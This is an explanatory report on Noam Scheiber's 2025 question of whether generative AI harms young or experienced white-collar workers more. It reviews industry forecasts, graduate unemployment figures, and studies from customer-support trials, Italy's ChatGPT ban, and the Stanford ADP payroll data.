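# Noam Scheiber on whether AI will hurt young or experienced workers more

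## Scheiber's July 2025 article and the question it asked

"Which Workers Will A.I. Hurt Most: The Young or the Experienced?", by Noam Scheiber, appeared in the New York Times in July 2025. It covers white-collar work, the office and professional jobs that generative AI (software that produces text and computer code on request) can now partly do. Scheiber reported that experts disagreed. Some expected novices to suffer most because they tend to do the simplest tasks, which are the easiest to automate. Others, including leaders of the AI industry, expected younger workers to benefit and experienced ones to be more vulnerable in the end. This account relies on published notices and commentary about the article, not on the newspaper's own page.

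Scheiber trained in economics and covers labor and the workplace for the Times; KCRW's guest page *Noam Scheiber* also lists an earlier post as senior editor at the New Republic. Scheiber has long been interested in the disappointments of young graduates, which predate AI chatbots. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Mutiny*, Scheiber's April 2026 book, many graduates took low-wage jobs during and after the Great Recession, and their unmet expectations fed a wave of union drives.

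### May to July 2025

The most quoted forecast of harm to novices came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on May 28, Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He and others feared that employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only after that replace existing staff with agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own.

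Axios printed no calculation behind the figure of one half. Anthropic's research at the time showed that people used AI models mainly to help with their work, though Amodei expected outright automation to overtake this use within a couple of years. The Axios article also discussed workers who were not beginners, quoting Mark Zuckerberg, who had said in January that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could do the job of a mid-level engineer.

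Amodei's forecast covers several more years. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he had begun to change his message by May. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this conclusion with Amodei's warnings. McCrory's conclusion bears more on Amodei's forecast for unemployment than on his forecast for entry-level jobs, which are a small enough part of the economy that they could shrink a good deal without moving the national rate much.

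On June 17, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees to expect a smaller workforce in the next few years, as Day and Soper (2025) reported in *Amazon's Jassy says AI will reduce company's corporate ranks*. The full message, which Amazon published, is more hedged than the headlines. Jassy wrote that the company would need fewer people in some current jobs and more in others, and that the net effect was hard to know, but that Amazon expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce its total corporate workforce. He did not say whether junior or senior staff would go. His closest hint was that employees who "become conversant in AI" would be well placed, which ties a worker's prospects to skill with the tools rather than years of service.

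Microsoft had already announced 6,000 layoffs in May, many of them engineers. On July 2 it began cutting about 9,000 more jobs, just under 4 percent of its staff. A spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Workers in Second Wave of Major Layoffs*, 2025) that the cuts would affect workers across teams, locations and tenure and would reduce layers of management. Phil Spencer, the head of its gaming division, used nearly the same words about management in a memo that Fortune (2025) quoted.

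Managers are usually experienced, so the cuts gave experienced workers a reason to worry. But the cuts are poor evidence that AI was doing anyone's job. Bloomberg described a company trying to control costs while it spent heavily on AI, and a company can cut staff to help pay for data centers without replacing them with software.

### Lightcap's reply

Between the Amazon message and the second round of Microsoft layoffs, two OpenAI executives responded publicly to Amodei. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, appeared in San Francisco in late June at a live recording of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast. They disagreed when one of the hosts asked whether half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear.

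Lightcap objected that OpenAI works with companies of every kind and had yet to see any of them replacing entry-level jobs wholesale, and said that Amodei, as a scientist, should go by the data. Lightcap did grant that the job market would change, as it had when farming fell from 40 percent of American employment in 1900 to 2 percent today and when Microsoft Excel arrived. A host replied that listeners had been writing in to say they were junior coders who had just lost their jobs.

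Later in the conversation Lightcap turned the forecast around. The workers whom companies really worried about, Lightcap said, were "more tenured" and attached to a routine. Lightcap gave several reasons:

- These workers were not adopting the tools, often because they thought them not worth their time.
- People in their twenties were arriving with years of practice and could see that AI would do some of their older colleagues' tasks much faster.
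- Managers wanted to modernize, and did not know what to do with someone who had spent 30 years at the company doing a job by rote.

Altman had already said that entry-level people would do best because they were the most fluent with the tools and the most ready to think in new ways. He also conceded that whole categories of jobs might vanish and that the change would come faster than earlier ones.

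Lightcap's claim had no more data behind it than Amodei's. It was based on what OpenAI heard from its customers, and OpenAI sells the product that the reluctant employees were declining to use. The claim is also narrower than it first appears, because it applies only to workers who refuse to learn the tool. They can reduce their risk by learning it, and Lightcap's argument gives no reason to think a 55-year-old who uses AI every day is at risk.

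*OpenAI's Sam Altman*, written for the student and graduate job site College Recruiter, presented the event as good news for beginners and left out the remark about long-serving staff that Scheiber quoted.

### What Scheiber reported

Chip Conley (2025), who writes about midlife, quoted the article at length in *Which Workers Will A.I. Hurt Most*. In those passages, Scheiber contrasted Amodei's forecast with Lightcap's remark to illustrate the two camps. The second camp also included people who don't sell software. Danielle Li, a professor at MIT, told Scheiber that a world in which "A.I. allows the skill to live outside of people" is bad for experienced workers, because employers pay them for skills that few others have. MIT News reproduced the remark. Unlike Lightcap's worry, Li's would apply equally to experienced workers who adopt the tools eagerly.

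Scheiber thought the answer would have large consequences. If entry-level jobs are most at risk, the country may have to rethink how it educates college students, or even what college is worth. If older workers are most at risk, large-scale layoffs could become a lasting feature of the labor market and bring economic and even political instability.

Readers took the piece as practical advice as well as economics. Jordan Jackson, a career coach at Appalachian State University, recommended it to students in a notice suggesting that the debate might affect their job search. Conley guessed that the answer would vary by industry, and that young people would fare badly in law and consulting, while expensive doctors might be in trouble in health care. On balance, Conley worried more about the young, and expected longer-serving workers and managers to become more effective with AI and need fewer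 people under them. Conley presented these views as impressions.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

Scheiber noted that rising unemployment among recent college graduates had heightened concern about AI's threat to beginners, but that the rise did not prove AI was the cause.

The figure in circulation came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.8 percent in March 2025, the highest in four years, as Nolan (2025) reported in *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads*. For all college graduates it was 2.7 percent, according to Fox Business' *Recent graduates facing 'deteriorated' labor market*. The bank's average for recent graduates from January to June was lower, at 5.3 percent, but up from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *'It was pretty daunting'* from KSHB, a Kansas City television station.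 Their unemployment rate was still about 5.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the New York Fed, and 42.5 percent of those with jobs were in work that does not usually require a degree.

The cause isn't clear from these numbers. Hiring was slowing across the economy in 2025, and economists whom Nolan cited attributed much of the slowdown to uncertainty over tariffs. When employers stop hiring for any reason, people who have just started looking for work are affected first. In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, Waldron traced most of the stories about a graduate crisis to the New York Fed's April 2025 report and a later one by the consultancy Oxford Economics, and pointed to a slower underlying change. Between 2006 and 2025, the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points, compared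 with 0.8 points for young graduates. People who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so graduates' unemployment rate can look worse by comparison even if their own prospects haven't changed.

The most developed rival explanation is remote work. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel (2026) and coauthors Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais observed that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while the rate for more experienced graduates fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. They then divided occupations by how easily people can do them from home. In jobs that suit remote work, such as software engineering, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost one percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In jobs that do not, such as mechanical engineering, the gap between young and older workers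 widened in 2020 but soon closed.

From this they estimated that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase among young graduates. They reason that beginners need teaching, which is harder at a distance. Records from one large company fit this explanation. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed, and after reopening it went back to hiring them, except on teams spread over several places.

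Software engineering is also a job that AI does well, so the effects of remote work and AI are easy to confuse. Emanuel and the two coauthors therefore compared occupations with similar AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI systems could do or speed up, and found the same pattern. The rise also began before AI tools had spread widely. The economists describe the 64 percent as a rough calculation, and it stops at 2024. This evidence makes the graduate figures weak support for Amodei's camp in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out that AI added to the problem afterwards.

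### Young, new, junior: what the words mean

Much of the disagreement comes from words that sound interchangeable. Experience means years in a line of work, tenure means years with one employer, and seniority means level in the hierarchy. None of these is the same as age. A 45-year-old nurse who retrains as a programmer is a beginner, and an engineer with fifteen years of experience who changed companies last month has almost no tenure. A clerk who has spent three decades in one office without supervising anyone has long tenure but little seniority.

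Amodei's forecast was about entry-level jobs, a category of seniority. The New York Fed groups people by age and education. Lightcap was talking about tenure, and Li about experience, or more exactly scarce skill. Scheiber also switched terms, writing "experienced workers" when he described the second camp and "older workers" when he described what would follow if that camp was right. Distinguishing these terms makes Amodei's and Lightcap's views partly compatible, because a company could stop hiring juniors and also ease out clerks with thirty years' tenure while keeping everyone in between.

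"Hurt" is just as imprecise. Employers may lay people off because of AI or never hire them, and this report calls both "displacement." AI can also lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. The main risk to young people is reduced hiring, since many of them have no job to lose, and there is little record of positions that are never advertised. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked just over 10,000 US job cuts to generative AI in the first seven months of 2025, Nolan reported, out of more than 806,000 that employers announced. That is little more than 1 percent, but a count of cuts leaves out the jobs that firms decided not to fill. Shopify's chief executive had told staff that year not to hire anyone for work AI could do. Axios disclosed that its managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it.

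Experienced workers have more to lose from layoffs and from a decline in the experience premium, the extra pay they get over beginners in the same occupation. If AI makes their skill less rare, as Li suggested, that premium could shrink even if they keep their jobs, and hiring and layoff figures would not show the loss. Young workers can also lose pay, though later, because people who start looking for work in a weak market tend to earn less and advance more slowly than those who start in a good one.

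So it matters which workers a study counts and which kinds of harm it can detect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest payroll study of the question, sorts workers by age. It finds that the harm to young workers came through reduced hiring, with no matching rise in departures or fall in base pay, so anyone looking only at layoffs would have missed it.

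## The two arguments and the research behind them by mid-2025

The case that AI hurts beginners most starts with how offices divide work. Employers give new people the simplest tasks, such as first drafts, routine queries and small bugs. These tasks rely mostly on codified knowledge, the kind people can learn from books or documents. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, so they are good at such tasks, and they cost far less than a salary. A firm with a fixed amount of work then needs fewer beginners, and the easiest way to have fewer is to stop hiring them.

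That argument can fail in two ways. A firm may hire beginners for what they will be able to do in five years, in which case it matters less that software can do their present tasks. The amount of work may also grow once the work gets cheaper.

The opposite argument is that AI will hurt experienced workers more. They earn more than beginners partly because they have tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. Older software was little threat to this knowledge because programmers had to spell out every step. Machine learning systems infer what to do from examples, so they can learn from records of good workers doing their jobs. If a beginner with an AI assistant performs nearly as well as a veteran, the veteran's knowledge is no longer scarce, so employers have less reason to pay extra for it and the experience premium falls.

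This argument holds only if the tool helps beginners more than veterans. If it made everyone 20 percent more productive, veterans would keep their proportional lead.

The arguments also assume different uses of AI. In the first, AI does a task in place of a worker, while in the second, it helps a beginner do the task. A company can often use the same model either way.

### "Generative AI at Work"

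By mid-2025 the best-known evidence for the second argument came from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied people who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. (Li is the MIT professor Scheiber quoted.) Most of the workers were in the Philippines. An outside vendor built an AI tool for them by further training one of OpenAI's GPT models on the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them. During a live chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The suggestions were visible only to the worker, who could ignore them.

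The company had a limited budget for the tool and the vendor had only two trainers, so workers got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let the economists compare workers who had just received the tool with workers who had not. Their data cover about 3 million chats and 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom got access.

Access raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30 percent, and those with two months at the company and the tool did as well as those with more than six months and no tool. People who had been there for over a year solved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their chats slipped slightly. (Some accounts give gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices. Those figures come from the first version, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues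 released in April 2023.)

Several checks suggest that the tool passed on know-how. During software outages, workers who had used it for a few months and followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The tool saved each worker the most time on problems that worker had rarely met. Weaker workers also began to write more like strong ones, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

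Novices caught up in a fraction of the usual time, while the best workers gained little from a tool trained on their own chats. But the study could not show whether the experience premium fell, because the economists had no data on individual pay, the company's overall demand for labor or whom it hired. Managers thought bonuses might have risen, and warned that companies tend to raise targets when too many people hit them.

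The "veterans" in this study also had much less tenure than the 30-year employees Lightcap had in mind. They had been with the company for more than a year, in an industry where about 60 percent of workers leave each year.

The study does not count against the first argument either. The company gave each chat to whoever was free, so novices did the same work as everyone else, and the tool could not answer customers by itself. The result might have been very different at a company that gave its easy questions to beginners and then let software answer them.

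A later field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), suggests some caution about the gains too. AI improved how workers there dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers.

### Why higher productivity does not settle who keeps a job

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. We can't tell from that figure whose hours would be cut.

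Suppose a support team has four veterans, who each handle 4 chats an hour, and four novices, who each handle 2. The team handles 24 chats an hour. Veterans earn $30 an hour and novices $18, so a chat costs $7.50 in wages when a veteran handles it and $9 when a novice does.

Suppose an AI assistant lifts the novices to 3 chats an hour and does nothing for the veterans. The team can now handle 28 chats an hour. If customers still bring only 24, the firm can handle them all with one fewer veteran. Dropping a novice instead would also work, but would save $18 an hour rather than $30. A novice's chat now costs $6, and a veteran would have to accept $24 an hour to match that. So the veterans face the loss of a job, a smaller pay premium or both.

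Suppose instead that 8 of the 24 chats are simple and the firm lets AI answer those by itself. The four veterans can handle exactly the 16 that remain, so the firm no longer needs the novices.

Output per worker rises from 3 chats an hour to about 3.4 when AI helps the novices, and to 6 when AI replaces them. Productivity figures alone would not show which workers had left.

Growing demand changes the result. Suppose better service raises the total to 36 chats an hour, a third of them simple. If AI is helping the novices, the firm keeps all eight people, and at these wages its best option is to hire three more novices. If AI is answering the simple chats, 24 harder ones remain and the firm needs two more veterans, but the novices are still out of work unless the firm trains them to handle the harder chats.

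Firms may also change how they use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought companies might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing stronger AI that replaces the workers altogether.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Support chats are fairly repetitive, and the second argument would be weaker if AI did not also help beginners with harder work. A temporary ban in Italy made it possible to test this in programming. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned four weeks later. If ChatGPT had been helping novice programmers, their output should have dropped when they lost it.

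Two groups of economists studied GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and reached opposite conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and four after. Less experienced Italians produced more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10 percent more likely to do any productive work on the site on a given day, though the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of their code. Experienced users' overall output barely changed, although they closed fewer issues, GitHub's term for problem reports.

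Kreitmeir and Raschky's main explanation is that ChatGPT gave novices faulty code that they could not easily spot and then spent time fixing. They also mention that the tool may have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Italian users' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. Among novices it fell by 15.2 percent, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Users in the middle of the experience range did, however, take up fewer new programming languages.

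Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other study's four-day window, which is shorter than a software project's cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they looked at only the first week of the ban, they still found an 8.7 percent fall in output across all users, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change.

The studies also define novices differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later, about half their sample, so some of their "less experienced" users had been on GitHub for six years. Bonabi and colleagues used the newest quarter of accounts. Both measure account age, so a programmer with twenty years of experience and a new account would count as a novice. Still, Kreitmeir and Raschky's broader group should mainly dilute a loss among true novices. It would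 turn the loss into a gain only if the others in the group had gained a good deal, and Bonabi and colleagues saw no sign of that.

The short baseline may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the ban with a single earlier week. Their placebo test, which treated that week as if the ban had already begun, found a small dip in accepted code among Italian users. Part of the later rise could therefore be a return to normal. An eight-week baseline is less sensitive to one unusual week.

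Neither group knew who had been using ChatGPT, or who got around the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The larger study is somewhat more convincing because it has a longer baseline, but even together the two are weak evidence for any claim about novice programmers. Both studies also cover ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and their explanation becomes weaker as models make fewer mistakes.

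### Expert and inexpert tasks

Even a clear answer from Italy would have shown only whether AI makes beginners more productive, not how it affects pay and jobs. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT offered a way to predict those effects in *Expertise*, a working paper they released in June 2025, a month before Scheiber's article. They argue that the effects depend on which part of an occupation a technology removes.

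They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some that need expertise and some that almost anyone can do. A worker has to be able to do every task left in the bundle. If software takes over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder, fewer people qualify for it, and those who do earn more. If software takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment grows and pay falls.

Their main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose work computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting software took over filing and basic bookkeeping, leaving accounting clerks with problem-solving. Inventory clerks were left mostly counting and stocking after inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and price calculations that had required training.

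| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in jobs | −32% | +175% |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern more widely when they compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They estimated how much expertise each task needed from the rarity of the words in its description. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall where the remaining work had become more expert, and the reverse tended to happen where it had become less expert. Apart from these changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

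Both arguments about AI fit this scheme. In the first, as with the accounting clerks, AI takes over the simple tasks, so beginners find it harder to get in and veterans earn more. In the second, as with the inventory clerks, AI supplies the expertise, so more people can do the job and veterans lose their wage premium. Amodei's camp could then be right about some occupations and Li about others.

Autor and Thompson point out in a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, that the same task, basic coding, may be a minor chore for a senior software engineer but the main expertise of a junior one. AI that writes basic code could therefore raise the value of the senior engineer's remaining work while removing much of what the junior has to offer.

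The clerk example calls for some caution, though. Autor and Thompson argue that accounting jobs were lost because fewer people could do the harder work. They acknowledge that each clerk may instead have become so productive that businesses had all the accounting they wanted. Their model excludes this by assuming that demand grows strongly when an occupation's services get cheaper. In the invented support team, that is the difference between 36 chats and 24. The data also describe whole occupations over four decades, so they don't show what happened to the people who were clerks in 1980.

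Applying the scheme to AI in advance is harder still. The software that changed the clerks' work followed explicit rules, so economists could guess which tasks it would take over. AI can also learn tacit skills from examples, and may take over the simple tasks first and the expert ones a few years later. Autor and Thompson describe a reversal of this kind in Amazon's warehouses, where software first removed much of the thinking from the job and robots may now remove much of the manual work, leaving fewer but more technical and better-paid jobs.

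## August 2025 to August 2026: fewer young workers hired in exposed jobs

A month after Scheiber's article, economists at Stanford University released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study that used payroll records to test whether AI was hurting young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the customer support study, and his colleagues have since revised it, most recently in August 2026. In the latest version, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as their employment in less exposed jobs. There is no comparable gap for older workers.

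### The payroll records

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people in the US. The economists kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company joining or leaving ADP would not look like hiring or job losses. They also left out part-time workers and anyone aged 70 or over. That left 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 among them.

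The sample is large, but compared with the American economy it has too many big firms, manufacturers and people in AI-exposed occupations, and too few shops and restaurants.

To measure exposure, the economists mainly used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and three coauthors published in 2024. Eloundou's team had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate how susceptible each task in a US government catalogue of occupations was to AI, and checked its ratings against human ones. Each occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. The Stanford economists ranked the occupations by score and divided them into fifths. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and home health aides are near the bottom. The economists also tried five other exposure measures, and on each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent.

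On the main measure, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of jobs fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it rose about 10 percent. Young employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of this "kept-pace shortfall" is growth elsewhere that exposed jobs didn't match, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

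Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the payroll data show no economy-wide job loss from AI. Young workers have little effect on these totals because there are few of them. They made up 7.4 percent of employment in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly tracker that uses similar ADP data. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment fell 1.9 percent.

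### Why the headline number changed

The study's successive headlines look like a steady climb, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Version | Data through | Measure | Result for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Relative decline, adjusted for firm-level shocks | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Relative decline, adjusted for firm-level shocks | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Kept-pace shortfall | 19% |
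| August 2026, looking back | July 2025 | Kept-pace shortfall | 15% |

The first two figures came from a statistical model that compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removed the effect of a company shrinking across the board. The kept-pace shortfall is not adjusted in this way. It grew from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, a rise of four points rather than the six suggested by comparing 13 with 19.

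Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modeling choices. But the older measure's results have also weakened. They improved how they match job titles to occupations, filled in some missing titles, added the newer data and reran the model under the original sample rules. The estimate for the most exposed fifth fell to roughly 5 percent, less than half its August 2025 size, and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at about 12 percent. With looser sample rules, both estimates are significant.

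There is still good evidence of a gap within firms, but the gap is less certain than it would seem from the 19 percent figure. Some of the 19 percent may reflect trouble at the kinds of firms that employ many exposed young people.

### Hiring, departures and the use of AI

The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, departures have become less common at every age and level of exposure, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Hiring also slowed, and among young workers it slowed more in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. This matches the first stage of Amodei's forecast, in which employers stop opening positions before they replace anyone.

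The declines are also largest where AI tends to substitute for workers. To measure this, the economists used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task and by how people use the model. The index counts use as automation when people hand the whole task over, and as complementary when they work through it with Claude or ask it to teach them something or check their work.

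In occupations where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30. The difference was close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use was not linked to job losses among young workers, and it was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers in their forties. The automation result held when the economists used Claude data from late 2025 and early 2026, but the pattern for complementary use became mixed.

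Interest rates and remote work seem unlikely to explain this pattern. But the index covers people who chose to use Claude, and they may use AI differently from employers in the same occupation.

### Résumés and job postings

ADP conceals the identities of its client firms, so the Stanford economists could not tell which firms used AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Its latest version, from May 2026, covers 2015 to 2025 and uses LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, plus almost 200 million job postings.

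The two Harvard economists counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator," someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work or to run it. They searched job postings for keywords, then used a language model to classify which postings fit that description. By March 2025 they had found 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7 percent of the firms and employed about 16 percent of the workers.

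Until the end of 2022, junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel. Junior employment then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effects of anything that affects the whole company, also gave a drop of about 9 percent. As in the payroll study, slower hiring explains most of the drop. Juniors at adopters became less likely to leave.

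These results concern seniority rather than age, so they bear more directly on Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs than the payroll data do. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do became less common in adopting firms' junior job postings. They found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior postings. Such a shift should appear if AI lets beginners do expert work, as the opposite argument holds.

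But junior employment started to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared and long before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. They can't test this directly, and they note that the decline could be temporary if those companies expected too much of AI.

Adopters might also differ from other firms in some way that hurt junior workers. Controlling for industry trends and testing for sensitivity to interest rates did not change the result. Remote work is harder to rule out, because earlier research cited in the Stanford study suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Many firms also use AI without advertising for an integrator, and counting them as non-adopters likely shrinks the measured effect.

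### What else could explain the gap

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* descriptive and say they can't yet give a definitive answer about what caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that critics have offered explanations other than AI. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work or noise from the pandemic. Brynjolfsson told the magazine that the gap is "not going away," whatever its cause.

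Overhiring is the easiest of these explanations to check. The gap barely changes when the economists exclude computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms.

Interest rates rose from March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Without any controls, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and controlling for rate sensitivity barely changes that gap. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. The economists acknowledge that their measure of rate sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected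 office work.

The trends from before ChatGPT are a more serious problem. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, partly because office workers kept their jobs when others lost theirs. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since lost about 30 points, and the first 13 only reversed the earlier gain. That reversal was complete by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for another 17 points.

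That is a good reason to look for a lasting cause, but that cause need not be AI. By these figures, exposed jobs fell behind by about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that in the authors' February 2026 update, with the fullest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. Something other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. If AI is responsible for the later ones, the data do not show when it took over from another cause.

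Remote work was the leading rival explanation for graduate unemployment, and the evidence on it conflicts. Using data from online profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. When the Stanford economists ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP records, the AI link instead grew stronger and the remote-work link shrank. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler identified juniors by role and the Stanford team by age. Remote work also does not explain the gap the Stanford team found in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

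Controlling for education weakens the AI explanation most. When the economists account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference falls to 9 points and is only marginally significant. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is not significant.

Controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. But if something else hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is the better one. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to age 30, so a decline in the quality of recent graduates can't fully explain it.

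### National surveys and studies that found little

The pattern is much weaker in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true figure could be zero. The gap was 13 points in the ADP sample.

Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In those industries, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew in both sources, but in the least exposed jobs it fell about 12 percent in the survey and rose about 15 percent in the payroll data. Part of the disagreement also comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly match, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. The 19 percent figure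 is therefore a poor guide to the whole country, but the payroll data look more reliable for the white-collar industries Scheiber was writing about.

Some researchers have found no clear effect of AI on employment. In 2025, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, published an analysis of the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, published another that year. Neither analysis found widespread job losses in exposed occupations, and neither did the payroll study.

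These null results are strong evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about beginners. The survey is well suited to detecting a broad collapse in exposed jobs, but it reaches only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, so it is poorly suited to detecting a decline among the youngest workers in particular occupations. The ADP sample has several times as many people aged 22 to 25 alone.

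A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard is harder to dismiss because it looked specifically at entry-level workers. Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues report that its 2025 version found minimal effects on those workers' earnings or hours. This suggests that AI need not hurt beginners soon after it arrives, although the study didn't cover American employers. The Stanford economists say labor market institutions, measures of AI adoption or statistical methods might explain why the Danish and American results differ, but they haven't settled which.

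### Graduate unemployment in 2026

Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 fell between the first and third quarters of 2026, though one might expect it to have kept climbing if employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. The rate was 5.7 percent in the first quarter, according to New York Fed figures in Quartz (2026). By the third quarter it was 5.2 percent, the lowest in more than a year, as the regional news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026). That was still well above the 3.6 percent of March 2019.

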